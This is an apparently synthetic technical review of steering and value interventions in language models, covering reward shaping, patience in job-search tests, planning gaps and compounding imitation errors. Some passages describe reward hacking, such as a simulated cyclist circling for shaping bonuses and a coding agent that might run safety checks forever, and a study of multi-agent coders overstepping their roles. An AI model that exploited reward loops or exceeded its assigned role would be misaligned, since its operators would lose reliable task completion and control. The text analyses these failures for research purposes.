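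Suppose a bicycle gets a reward of −1 for each ordinary step and 100 for the final step into the goal. To encourage progress, the designer adds a bonus of 3 for every ordinary step forward. A step forward now gives −1 + 3 = 2 and a step back still gives −1, so going forward and back gives a total of 1. With no discounting and no time limit, the bicycle can get more reward by going back and forth forever than by reaching the goal. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm had this problem with a simulated cyclist. They rewarded it for driving towards a goal without penalizing it for driving away, and it rode in circles around the starting point.

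Ng, Harada and Russell's solution gives every state a number, its potential Φ, and makes the bonus for moving from state s to state s′ depend on the difference:

F(s, s′) = β · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

In the bicycle example, the potentials of the four positions are 0, 3, 6 and 9. A step forward adds 3 to the reward and a step back subtracts 3, so the loop's net reward is −2, as it was before the designer intervened. In general, the bonuses along a run cancel one another, except for a term fixed by the starting state and a term at the end that the agent can't exploit. The shaping lowers the long-run value of every action in a state by the same amount, Φ(s), so the ranking of those actions doesn't change. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any bonus without this form changes the best policy in some environment.

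Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that a learner given these bonuses makes the same updates as one that starts with the potentials as its value estimates. The safe bonuses therefore act as hints about which states are valuable.

A value intervention is meant to change the best policy, so a bonus for fairness or caution at each step cannot be of the safe kind. Its effect depends on the routes and loops in the environment. A coding agent that earned a small reward for every safety check might learn to keep running checks and never finish its task. The theorem concerns agents that maximize total reward, so it applies most directly to training with step-by-step rewards. A steered model may not pursue any total so consistently, and may never discover such a loop.

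### Whether steering reaches the model's view of the future

Among several relevant 2026 experiments, the clearest counterexample to the idea that interventions affect only immediate appeal comes from *The Value Axis* (Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey, 2026). The researchers searched Qwen3-8B's activations for an estimate of how likely the model's current approach was to succeed. They used 300 synthetic conversations in which a model has to guess a hidden rule for rewriting a paragraph, such as "include a dash", and receives +1 or −1 after each attempt. Once the model has learned the rule, its chance of success rises at the moment its text satisfies the rule. The researchers subtracted the activations before that moment from those after it and averaged the differences to get a direction they call the value axis.

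On competition mathematics problems, steering the model towards high value along this axis made it persist with its approach, and steering it towards low value made it backtrack more often. Expected success is similar to a continuation value, so steering can change a model's estimate of future outcomes.

One-shot training can also affect the value axis. Jiang and colleagues used direct preference optimization to train 50 copies of the model to pick a particular word from short lists. The preferred word scored highest on the value axis in 21% of trials before training, which is about chance, and in 36% afterwards. When the researchers told some of these models to use their preferred word in function and variable names, the models wrote code with fewer comments, as they did when steered towards high value. A preference that affected only word choice in training had also changed how confidently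 the models approached an unrelated task.

This is evidence against the claim that one-shot interventions don't change estimates of the future, but it should give a developer little reassurance, because the training moved the estimate for no good reason. A variable's name has no bearing on whether the code works. The axis also seems to reflect the model's confidence in its own course rather than the value of the options in front of it. A job searcher needs to compare options, but raising an option's value on the axis while the option was still part of the user's prompt did not make the model choose it more often.

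Mráz and Shenk's steering vector shifted choices mostly at long delays. If it had made the later payment more appealing by a fixed amount, it should have shifted choices about equally at every delay. At ten years, the later payment the model demanded was over 56 times as large under the strongest short-term steering as under the strongest long-term steering. The median ratio across all delays was 4.9. This looks more like a change in patience, or how steeply the model discounts later payments, than a general liking for the word "later", although very short delays also leave less room for preferences to differ.

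The same vector affected planning. Mráz and Shenk had the model write travel itineraries for 180 requests and counted how many commonsense checks the plans passed. Moderate long-term steering raised the pass rate, while short-term steering and very strong long-term steering lowered it. The long-term answers used to build the vector also tended to be more abstract and systematic, and that style could have improved the itineraries without any change in patience. The money questions included every amount and delay, so the model had no continuation value to work out.

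### Information about the future that does not reach the action

A model may estimate the future well and still not act on the estimate. *Represented but Not Used* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models in WebShop and in a navigation task called Grid. In Grid, the agent has 24 steps to reach a goal on a five-by-five map and sees only the cells next to it. The researchers trained a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the model's activations, to predict how far from the goal each possible move would leave the agent.

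The probe ranked the best move first while the model chose a worse one in 34% to 58% of the Grid states, depending on the model. The reverse, where the model chose the best move but the probe ranked another first, happened in less than 2%. For WebShop, the team estimated the value of clicking on a product by playing out 40 continuations from each click. The probe was right and the model wrong in 40% to 44% of cases, while the reverse happened in 8% to 13%.

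The researchers trained the probe on correct answers, so these numbers may partly reflect the probe combining information that the model itself never combines. The Grid probe picked the right move even when an obstacle blocked the direct route, which rules out a crude rule about distance but doesn't prove that the model itself had compared the moves.

Steering along the probe's own direction had weak and inconsistent effects on the models' choices, so a direction that reveals a value need not control behaviour. Rios-Sialer and colleagues found a similar gap in Qwen3-4B, where they could read time preference most accurately at layer 26 but steering worked best at layers 19 to 22. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* reports only a weak causal effect from steering with probes for task preferences in Gemma 3 27B, the model whose patience Cook and colleagues could not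 shift.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tested whether Qwen3-4B could connect its time preference to a deadline. They offered it $20,000 in six months or a much larger sum in ten years, and set a deadline of one to five years for the result. Only the smaller sum could arrive in time, but the model chose the larger one 47% to 53% of the time. Its choice depended mainly on the order in which the options appeared, and the size of the reward made almost no difference.

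If a model does not reason from a deadline to a choice, a vector for patience cannot by itself make it do so. Frontier commercial models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, chose coherently 95% to 100% of the time, so not all language models fail this way. The failure may matter more for models the size of those in the Federal Reserve study.

### When a correctly installed preference still fails

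Even an intervention that installed a preference perfectly could have disappointing results over time, because some preferences rank the same two outcomes differently depending on when the agent considers them. The economist Robert Strotz identified this problem in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955).

Suppose an agent has a *present bias* of 0.5, meaning that it gives half weight to any payoff that isn't immediate, with no further discounting. It can have 100 on day 10 or 150 on day 11. On day 0, both payoffs are in the future, so the agent values them at 50 and 75 and plans to wait for the 150. On day 10, the 100 is immediate and counts in full, while the 150 still counts as 75, so the agent takes the 100.

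An ordinary discount factor can't cause this reversal, because one day's delay reduces a payoff by the same proportion whether the day is near or far. Present bias also makes one-shot tests misleading. An agent asked on day 0 about payments on days 10 and 11 gives the patient answer however strong its bias is, because the bias reduces the value of both payments by the same proportion. The tester would conclude that the agent is patient, even though it would choose impatiently once day 10 arrived.

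What happens next depends on how the agent deals with its own future choices. Add an offer of 60 on day 5, which ends the game if the agent accepts it. Economists and philosophers distinguish three ways of choosing:

- A *naive* agent assumes that it will follow its current plan. On day 5 it expects to get the 150, now worth 75, so it turns down the 60. On day 10 it changes its mind and takes the 100.
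- A *sophisticated* agent predicts what it will do later and treats that as a fact. On day 5 it foresees that it will take the 100 on day 10. That prospect is worth only 50 to it now, so it takes the 60.
- A *resolute* agent, a type that the philosopher Edward McClennen defended in 1990, adopts the best plan on day 0 and carries it out. It waits and gets 150.

The same preference leads to payments of 100, 60 and 150. The sophisticated agent understands itself better than the naive one but ends up with less money, even though on day 0 it would pay up to 45 for a binding commitment to wait.

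Now suppose that an intervention weakens the present bias by raising the weight on future payoffs from 0.5 to 0.65. The naive agent still gets 100 and the resolute agent still gets 150. The sophisticated agent now values the 100 at 65 on day 5, turns down the 60 and ends with 100. An evaluator who looked only at the payments would conclude that the intervention had worked on one agent and failed on the other two, although it had changed all three agents' preferences equally.

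Which of these agents a language model resembles probably depends on its set-up. An agent that rereads its own written plan has an added reason to follow it. How a model reasons can also change its present bias. Rios-Sialer and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning strengthened this bias in a 4-billion-parameter model but made an 8-billion-parameter model more patient. They leave conversations and agent tasks, where a model could later be tempted to abandon its plan, to future work.

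### Steering that depends on the state

The obvious response is to vary the strength of the intervention. Steering software can measure the model's activations at each moment and adjust the strength accordingly.

Fixed vectors misfire often enough to justify the effort. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) cites a finding by Tan and colleagues that a standard contrastive vector pushes behaviour the wrong way on 30% to 50% of inputs. Some of this variation is predictable. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) describes a classifier that uses the model's internal states over the first few tokens of a reply to predict whether a steering attempt will succeed. It scored about 0.7 on unfamiliar concepts, where 1 is perfect.

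The simplest conditional method, CAST, is a switch that turns steering on when the activations resemble a chosen pattern. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, replace the switch with a dial. They train a classifier at each layer to separate examples of unwanted text from neutral text. For every token, the classifier gives a number g between 0 and 1, and the software mixes the original activation h with its steered version T(h):

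h′ = (1 − g) · h + g · T(h)

The method, DSAS, reduced toxic language with less damage to the model's other abilities than steering everything equally.

Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, instead learn the strength directly from examples of the desired output. Their method, CLAS, keeps the steering vector v but calculates its strength from the current activation:

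h′ = h + (c · h + c₀) · v

Here c is a learned list of weights and c₀ is a constant. With only ten training examples per task, CLAS beat fixed steering for nearly every combination of 11 tasks and four models. Hsu and colleagues also tested DSAS and found it no better than a fixed strength. The two teams were partly measuring different things, since Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues wanted to leave harmless text alone, whereas Hsu and colleagues scored how often a model performed the target task.

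DSAS can weaken an intervention but never reverse it, whereas the strength in CLAS can be positive in one place and negative in another. This difference matters for state-dependent policies. In one demonstration, CLAS made one field of a structured reply more positive and another more negative, which a fixed strength cannot do.

Other methods adapt to different features of the computation. *Angular Steering* (2025) rotates activations instead of adding to them, and one variant applies the rotation selectively, depending on context. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) uses an engineering technique to correct accumulated errors, but its feedback runs between layers of the network rather than between decisions. *Efficient Reasoning Exploration via State-Conditioned Latent Steering with Progress Guidance* (2026) comes closer to sequential choice by steering a model's reasoning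 towards steps that make progress on the problem.

Conditional steering has also worked in runs with many steps. In *Mind Your Own Role*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied teams of model-driven agents that write software together. An agent sometimes does another's job; a reviewer, for example, might rewrite code that it should only comment on. The researchers built a vector for each role, trained a detector to estimate the probability of overstepping as the agent writes, and multiplied the vector by that probability. In one system, the share of tasks with at least one overstep fell from 42.7% to 7.8%, compared with 11.5% after fine-tuning. In another, it fell from 25.3% to 7.8%.

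This is good evidence that a state-dependent push can hold up over a long run, but detecting when to push for patience would be harder than detecting when a reviewer is rewriting code. Rewriting is visible in the reviewer's current output, whereas the choice to reject a wage of 60 depends on offers that haven't arrived.

Luo and colleagues used estimates of the future. In every new state, their controller uses a probe to read the value of each available action from the model's activations, then pushes the model towards the best one. The push follows the change in activations that normally accompanies a change in value, rather than the probe's direction. They learned this change from comparisons such as the same map with a cell blocked or free.

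| Model | Grid success rate, before and after steering | WebShop reward, before and after steering |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14% → 30% | 0.473 → 0.501 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 58% → 64% | 0.417 → 0.458 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 59% → 68% | 0.358 → 0.452 |

Every result improved, although each Grid figure comes from only 100 maps, and the smaller gains there were six and nine extra successes. The Grid runs also used a rule that replaced moves into known obstacles with the best valid move, so steering may not account for the whole gain. In WebShop, the value estimates ranked two products correctly about 80% of the time. Luo and colleagues suggest that errors in these estimates may have cancelled some of the benefit over longer runs.

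These results show that steering can take the future into account, but they concern competence rather than values, because the controller helps an agent reach a goal that the task already sets. To make a job searcher more patient in the same way, a developer would need value estimates that reflect the new discount factor. In the uniform-wage example, the developer would first have to solve for the reservation wage, and few practical tasks have a formula like the one that makes this possible.

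## Telling changed values from poor planning and weak measurement

An intervention can be strong and still produce a weak result in job search. Steering may have made the model more patient without the test detecting it, or the model may have become more patient and then miscalculated what a patient worker should do. A stronger steering vector wouldn't fix either problem, because the first requires a better test and the second requires a model that plans better.

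### What a coarse test can miss

A tester finds a reservation wage by asking about particular offers, so the gaps between those offers limit the precision of the result. Suppose again that every wage between 0 and 100 is equally likely and that there is no unemployment benefit. A tester who asks about offers of 10, 20, 30 and so on will get the same answers from every searcher with a discount factor between 0.55 and 0.69, because their reservation wages all lie between 30 and 40. An intervention that raised the discount factor from 0.56 to 0.68 would therefore appear to have no effect.

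Noise also makes small changes in β hard to detect. If estimates of β vary between experiments about as much as they did for Cook and colleagues, with a standard deviation of 0.25, a researcher comparing two separate sets of experiments needs about 100 in each for an 80% chance of detecting a rise of 0.1. Running the same experiments with and without the vector would reduce that number.

But weak measurement is a poor explanation for the study's clearest failure, Gemma 3's resistance to steering. Gemma 3's thresholds were among the easiest to measure, and the same test detected large changes in Phi 4.

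### One threshold, many preferences

Even an exact threshold isn't enough to infer a discount factor. In 1994 the economist John Rust showed that, in a broad class of models of repeated choice, any discount factor can fit the same behaviour if the researcher can adjust each option's immediate value. The worker whose benefit made her look patient was one example. The table compares her with three other searchers who also turn down every offer under 50 when wages range from 0 to 100.

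| Discount factor β | Value of a period without work | Threshold, wages 0 to 100 | Threshold, wages 0 to 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 37.5 | 50 | 76 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 50 | 100 |
| 0.9 | −62.5 | 50 | 112 |

The searcher in the top row ignores the future but enjoys free time. The one in the bottom row is very patient but hates being unemployed.

Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar showed in 2002 that adding something that changes future prospects without changing today's payoffs helps a researcher recover the discount factor. The range of wages does this, and it separates the four searchers in the last column.

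Cook and colleagues varied several things of this kind, including the average wage and the chance that the process ends. But they estimated β separately for each experiment, assuming that the model cares only about the income in the prompt. The assumption is reasonable given the instruction to maximize income, but it would make a general push towards waiting look like patience.

Computer scientists face the same difficulty when they try to infer an agent's rewards from its behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out in 2000 that many reward functions make the same policy optimal. A reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because no action is better than another.

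Ng and Russell assumed that the agent plans perfectly. In 2018, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed that the problem is worse without that assumption. A worker who turns down low offers may want money and plan well. Or he may want to be poor but plan so badly that he always does the opposite of what he wants, or he may want nothing and just follow a rule. Each account fits every choice he could make. Preferring the simplest account doesn't help, because the strange ones are about as simple as the sensible one. A researcher therefore has to assume something about how the agent plans, and can't confirm that assumption from the choices alone.

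### Impatience, pessimism and risk aversion

Less exotic explanations are also hard to tell apart. Take the two-period problem again, with a benefit of 20 and offers of 10, 30, 50 or 80. A patient worker with β = 0.9 turns down a first offer of 30. Three other workers accept it:

- The *impatient* worker has β = 0.5, as before.
- The *pessimistic* worker has β = 0.9 but believes that the offer of 80 will never come. She expects an average of 33.3 next period, so waiting is worth 50 and accepting is worth 57.
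- The *risk-averse* worker has β = 0.9 and correct beliefs, but she values each payment at its square root. On that scale, accepting is worth 10.41 and waiting is worth 10.31.

All three reject a first offer of 10 and accept 30, 50 or 80, so asking about these four offers can't tell them apart. Asking about more closely spaced offers would reveal slightly different thresholds, but these could mislead. An economist who assumed that the workers had correct beliefs and no aversion to risk would estimate a discount factor of 0.34 for the pessimist and 0.61 for the risk-averse worker, when both are 0.9.

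A better question is what each worker would do if waiting guaranteed an income of 45 next period. The pessimist and the risk-averse worker would now wait, and only the impatient worker would take the job. Asking the other two what they would expect to earn by waiting without the guarantee would then identify the pessimist.

Cook and colleagues faced this ambiguity with their patience and risk vectors. The two vectors had similar effects, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the models treated the problem as one about waiting or one about risk. The risk vector that moved Phi 4's estimated discount factor may have changed the model's attitude to risk, as intended, without changing its patience.

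### Whether the models were planning

All these workers calculate what the future is worth to them, but the models may not have done so. The table shows the change in reservation wage, in dollars, associated with a rise of one standard deviation in each economic detail in Cook and colleagues' regressions. For most models, the reservation wage was around 190 to 245 dollars in the asset game.

| Model | Benefit | Average wage | Spread of wages | Chance of ending |
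|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 26.1 | 29.5 | 5.2 | −0.3 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 32.8 | 24.3 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 29.2 | 26.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| OLMo 2 | 16.5 | 38.1 | 4.3 | 5.6 |
| Phi 4 | 11.3 | 41.7 | 0.9 | −0.4 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 4.2 | 47.2 | −1.1 | −1.0 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 3.8 | 48.5 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| Mistral v0.3 | −4.8 | 40.4 | −18.0 | 1.6 |

A good searcher becomes choosier when wages are more spread out, because high offers become more likely and she can refuse the low ones. She becomes less choosy when the search is more likely to end. Most of the models barely responded to either change, and two responded in the wrong direction. OLMo 2 became choosier when the search was more likely to end, and Mistral v0.3 became much less choosy when wages were more spread out, although the Mistral estimate comes from only 134 experiments.

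One explanation is that the models used a rule of thumb, such as accepting any offer near or above the average wage, adjusted somewhat for the benefit. Such a rule contains no estimate of the future, so a vector for patience would have nothing to change, however well it worked elsewhere.

But impatience can produce a similar pattern even when a searcher uses no rule of thumb. The next table gives the best thresholds for three searchers. The benefit is zero except in the last column.

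| β | Wages 25 to 75 | Wages 0 to 100 | Wages 0 to 100, 10% chance of ending each period | Wages 0 to 100, benefit of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25 | 27 | 24 | 39 |
| 0.8 | 42 | 50 | 43 | 57 |
| 0.95 | 58 | 72 | 56 | 76 |

Doubling the spread of wages raises the threshold by about 2 points when the discount factor β is 0.5 and by more than 14 points when it is 0.95. If a searcher is so impatient that her threshold lies below every offer, the best threshold is (1 − β) times the benefit plus β times the average wage, so the spread has no effect. Gemma 3 and the two Mistral Small models gave similar weight to the benefit and the average wage, so they could be following a rule of thumb or calculating correctly with a low discount factor.

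The behavior of the two Phi 4 reasoning models is harder to explain as good planning. A higher benefit matters a lot to an impatient searcher and little to a patient one (last column). These models nearly ignored the benefit, as a patient searcher would, but they also nearly ignored the spread and the chance of ending, as an impatient one would. A threshold tied to the average wage would also fall below the benefit whenever the benefit was high. This may help explain why the researchers could not recover a discount factor in more than half of these models' experiments with a reservation wage.

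The strength of this argument depends on how widely the researchers varied each detail, and they do not report the ranges. For a searcher with β = 0.95 and wages from 0 to 100, raising the chance of ending from 1% to 2% lowers the best threshold by only 2 points. If the study used a similarly narrow range, a small coefficient would be correct. Publishing the parameter values would let readers calculate the best threshold for each experiment and compare it with the model's.

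A more direct way to test for a rule of thumb is to change the problem so that the rule and a proper calculation give different answers. *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did this with the St. Petersburg game. The game pays 2 dollars if a coin lands heads on the first toss, and the payout doubles for each extra toss it takes to get heads. Its expected payout is infinite, but people will usually pay only a small amount to play.

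Most of the 28 models they tested also made small offers, with a median of $10 at the higher of two randomness settings. When the researchers limited the game to 20 tosses, which reduces its expected payout to $21, 26 of the 28 models offered exactly $21. Many of them therefore offered more for the game once it was worth less. A consistently cautious player would not do this, even though the low offers in the original game looked like caution. In job search, a similar test would hold the average wage and the benefit fixed while making very high wage offers much more common.

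### Knowing the right action and taking another

A model can also calculate correctly but not act on the result. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) tested this with bandit problems, in which an agent presses buttons to learn which one gives the most reward. Pressing an unfamiliar button may mean less reward now, but what the agent learns can improve every later choice. A standard method, UCB, scores each button by its average reward so far plus a bonus for having been pressed rarely, and the agent presses the button with the highest score.

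Schmied and colleagues asked Gemma 2 27B to write out this method, calculate the scores and act on them, for 50 steps in each of 64 problems. Its calculations gave the right button the highest score 87% of the time. In those cases, it pressed that button only 21% of the time, and pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried 58% of the time (the paper's introduction gives 64%). They call this the *knowing-doing gap*.

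The model did much better when the researchers made it try every button at the start, with results close to those of the UCB method. It could use information about the buttons once it had it, but it didn't give up immediate reward to get that information. Training a 2-billion-parameter version on rewards from the game also made it try more of the buttons, and a bonus for each untried button raised the share it explored from about 50% to 70%.

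Gemma 2 27B is the predecessor of the Gemma 3 model that resisted steering in job search. If Gemma 3 has a similar gap, a vector could make its reasoning more patient without changing its answer. The published results cannot show whether this happened, because the job-search prompts asked only for a yes or no, while some of the dictator-game prompts also asked for a rationale. Schmied and colleagues tested only Gemma 2 models, and the gap may be smaller in newer ones.

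### Preferences that do not motivate

Even a preference that a model expresses consistently may not affect how hard the model works. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) first had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving the lives of people from different countries or adopting different policies, and used these choices to rank the outcomes for each model. The rankings were coherent enough to predict about 94% of held-back choices.

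The models then wrote essays, translations, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures. The prompt said that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's work won a competition. The model had ranked this outcome high in one version of the prompt and low in the other. Other language models judged which of the two pieces was better without seeing the promised outcome.

| Comparison | How often the first version won |
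|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Added appeal to make an effort against none | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance, and a larger gap between the outcomes did not improve it. Letting the models reason before writing essays made no difference either. The other rows show that the models could write better or worse and that the judges could tell the difference. According to a related post, *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, the researchers chose these writing tasks because an appeal for effort improved the results. The same appeal had not raised scores on three standard tests of science, mathematics and coding.

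This is good evidence that a ranking of outcomes need not act as an incentive. It is weaker evidence about job search, where the model chooses between options rather than working harder for one of them. A conscientious writer might also do her best whatever the prize. Zhou and Ackerman cite a study by Slama and colleagues in which preferences predicted the models' advice about donations but had mixed or no effects on task performance. Developers should therefore test an intervention on the kind of behaviour it is supposed to change, because it could reverse a model's ranking of two outcomes without changing the quality of its work.

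### Estimating preferences and mistakes together

Instead of assuming that a model plans perfectly, researchers can estimate its planning and its preferences at the same time. Abels and colleagues did this for the models whose choices they compared across one-shot questions and short games. Their formula for the probability that a model takes an action a is:

P(a) = (1 − ε) · [ (1 − ω) · p_full(a) + ω · p_one(a) ] + ε / n

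With probability ε, the model picks at random from its n possible actions. Otherwise, it chooses based on the immediate result alone with probability ω, or on all the remaining rounds. The choice probabilities in these two cases, p_one and p_full, are higher for actions with higher value and include a tendency to repeat or avoid the previous action. The calculation of p_full also includes a discount factor. The researchers estimated these parameters together with the weights the model puts on money, equality and the environment.

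The data came from 500 randomly varied scenarios for each game. The researchers ran 100 of these scenarios ten times each to measure how much a model's choices varied in the same scenario. They then tested the fitted formula on scenarios they had left out of the fitting. It predicted choices better than a version that assumed perfect planning and the preferences described in the persona prompt. It also did better than a version that kept the described preferences and fitted only the mistakes. On most measures, it did better than a version that fitted the preferences but assumed nearly perfect planning. Both the fitted preferences and the fitted mistakes therefore seem to help explain the models' choices.

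The formula can predict choices better and still divide their causes incorrectly. Abels and colleagues acknowledge that more than one division may fit the same data. For instance, a person might contribute little to a common fund because they care little about their partner, ignore later rounds or give those rounds less weight. Before seeing the data, the researchers assumed that careful, far-sighted choice was more likely than error. When several explanations fit equally well, this assumption favours the one with fewer planning errors, so some mistakes may be counted as preferences.

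If a model started to care twice as much about everything, it would choose the better option more reliably. The same would happen if it became more careful, so its choices alone can't distinguish the two changes. The estimation method therefore makes the weights add up to one, which means the estimates can show a change in the model's priorities but not a change in how strongly it cares overall.

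### An experiment that would separate the explanations

None of these studies applies one intervention to the same choice while adding the difficulties of job search one at a time. The two-period problem makes this fairly easy. In each version below, the model can have 30 now and 30 next period, or wait. Every version would use the same model and the same patience vector at the same strength.

| Version | What the prompt says about waiting | What a newly weaker effect would suggest |
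|---|---|---|
| Certain payments | 20 now and 45 next period | The vector does little to change patience |
| Uncertain payments | 20 now, then 20, 30, 50 or 80 with equal probability | Attitudes to risk interfere |
| Job search with the future supplied | A benefit of 20 now, then one of the same four incomes, 45 on average | The job-search setting interferes |
| Full job search | A benefit of 20 now, then an offer of 10, 30, 50 or 80 | The model plans poorly |

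With an offer of 30, someone with no aversion to risk should switch from accepting to waiting at a discount factor of 2/3 in every version. Offers of 25, 28 and 32 move that point to 0.25, 0.47 and 0.92, respectively. The researchers could therefore estimate patience on the same scale each time and see where the vector's effect shrinks.

Researchers would also need to show that each version can detect a change. One way is to add a plain instruction, such as "count money next period at half its value." If the instruction changes the answers in all four versions and the vector changes them only in the first, the vector's failure in the other three is not due to an insensitive test. Researchers would also need the usual comparison with random vectors of the same size.

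A two-period search may be too easy to reveal poor planning, so a fuller experiment should include longer searches. It is then harder to tell the model what continuing to search is worth, because that depends on the searcher's patience. A single figure based on the old discount factor would be too low for a model that had become more patient. The prompt could instead list the average income in each later period for several strategies, such as holding out for 50 or for 80. The model would not have to predict anything, but it would still have to decide how much the later income was worth.

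All these versions end after one reply. In a further version, the model would receive another offer each time it turned one down, with its earlier refusals still in context. If the vector's effect held up in the full job search but faded in this version, neither the discounting nor the planning of a single choice could explain the loss.

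## Compounding errors and drift over long runs

During a run, a model's mistakes can lead it into situations that no tester chose. This can undermine an intervention that works well on every choice a developer checks. It can't explain why steering failed on the job-search questions, because those don't involve a run.

Suppose a developer trains an agent to install software updates cautiously, using records of a careful engineer at work. The engineer always makes a backup first, so the records never show what to do when an update fails and no backup exists. The agent makes the engineer's choice 99% of the time. But if it skips a backup and the update fails, it faces a situation its training never covered, and the 99% figure doesn't predict what it will do there.

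### How a 1% error rate can cost half a run

Researchers call learning from such records *imitation learning*. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the loss in performance from small errors can grow with the square of the length of the run.

Take a run of T steps in which each step costs 1 if it goes badly and 0 if it goes well, and an expert who never incurs a cost. The trained policy disagrees with the expert with probability ε, averaged over the states that the expert visits. The argument goes as follows:

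1. Until its first mistake, the policy visits the same states as the expert, so ε applies. The chance of a mistake somewhere in the T steps is therefore at most Tε.
2. After that mistake, the policy may be in states that the expert never visited, where ε is no guide. At worst, every remaining step goes badly, and the policy loses up to T steps.
3. The expected loss is therefore at most Tε × T = T²ε.

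With ε = 0.01 and T = 50, the chance of a mistake is at most 50%, and the expected loss is at most 25 steps, or half the run. A policy can reach this limit. Because ε is an average over the 50 steps, the policy could choose wrongly on the first step in half of its runs and make no other mistakes on the expert's states. If it cannot recover from a wrong first step, it loses all 50 steps in those runs.

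The loss is smaller if the chance of a first mistake is 1% at every step, because many first mistakes then come late. The policy makes its first mistake at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1) and loses T − t + 1 steps. Multiplying the two and summing over all steps gives an expected loss of 10.9 steps.

Being able to recover from mistakes makes a much bigger difference. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) proves a bound of uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If each mistake adds cost only at the step where it happens, u is 1 and the bound is Tε.

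| After a mistake, with ε = 0.01 and T = 50 | Expected steps lost |
|---|---|
| The policy recovers at once | 0.5 |
| Each mistake costs up to five steps | at most 2.5 |
| The policy never recovers, and a first mistake is equally likely at every step | 10.9 |
| The policy never recovers, and all mistakes come at the first step | 25 |

In the first two rows, ε is the error rate on the states that the policy itself reaches. The environment may make it possible to recover from an error, but the policy also has to be able to choose the actions that do so.

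The same arithmetic applies to tests of value interventions. A steered model that makes the intended choice on 99% of isolated questions is compatible with every row of the table.

Language models have a version of this problem whenever they generate text. In training they usually predict each word from correct preceding text, but in use they continue their own output. Ross and colleagues cite a 2006 example by Kääriäinen in which a program errs 1% of the time when it is given the correct previous output. When it uses its own outputs instead, it makes about 9.4 errors in 50 steps, because after one error its outputs stay wrong until a second error corrects them.

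### Training on the learner's own states

Ross and colleagues' remedy, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), collects training examples from the states that the learner reaches:

1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Run the policy and record the states it visits.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data and train a new policy on everything.
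5. Repeat, and keep the policy that performs best in validation.

In one test, a racing game, an early policy may drift to the edge of the track, where the expert never drove. The expert's answers then show the policy how to steer back. The expert can also take the controls some of the time in early rounds, because a poor policy would otherwise spend much of its time in states that a better one would never visit.

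After a number of rounds roughly proportional to T, at least one policy has an error rate on the states it visits that is close to the best any single policy could achieve on all the states visited in training. If mistakes are recoverable, the total loss then grows in proportion to T instead of T².

This guarantee depends on having an expert who can give the right answer in any state the learner reaches, and on a policy that can fit all those answers. Both are harder to find for values than for driving. People may agree that an agent should treat customers equally but disagree about what it should do after it has favoured one of them. Few people could judge the four-hundredth step of a software task without studying the steps before it. Some mistakes, such as emailing a confidential file to a stranger, also can't be undone even with an expert's advice.

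### When the cost grows with the square, and when it does not

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which every learning method's error grows quadratically with the length of the run. Ross and Bagnell's earlier worst-case example did not establish this, because a learner could solve that example perfectly after one demonstration.

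Suppose an expert demonstrates N runs of H steps in an environment with S states. At each step, the learner has a chance of roughly S/N of being in a state where it has never seen the expert act. It then has to guess, and a wrong guess leads to a state it can't recover from. By step t, the chance that this has happened is about St/N. Adding this up over H steps gives an expected loss proportional to SH²/N. With 10 states, 1,000 demonstrations and 50 steps, the formula gives 25, up to a constant factor. In this worst case, DAgger does no better than plain imitation, even though it can ask the expert what to do during training.

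A learner that already knows how actions change the state can do better because it can plan a way back. In *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally*, Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2021) proved that such a learner's worst-case performance loss grows with H to the power of 1.5. Making a run four times as long multiplies this loss by 8 instead of 16.

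In other settings, a longer run may not make imitation any harder. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) cites a 2024 result of this kind by Foster and colleagues for learners that minimize log loss, the usual training objective for language models. The log loss of a run is the sum of the log losses at its steps, so a low total limits the chance that the learner departs from the expert anywhere in the run. If that chance is 1%, the learner loses on average at most half a step's worth of performance over a 50-step run.

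The two results are compatible because they depend on different assumptions. In Rajaraman and colleagues' worst case, the expert may follow a different rule at every step, so the learner has more rules to learn in a longer run. If the expert follows one rule throughout, a longer demonstration contains more examples of that rule, and the error rate per step can fall.

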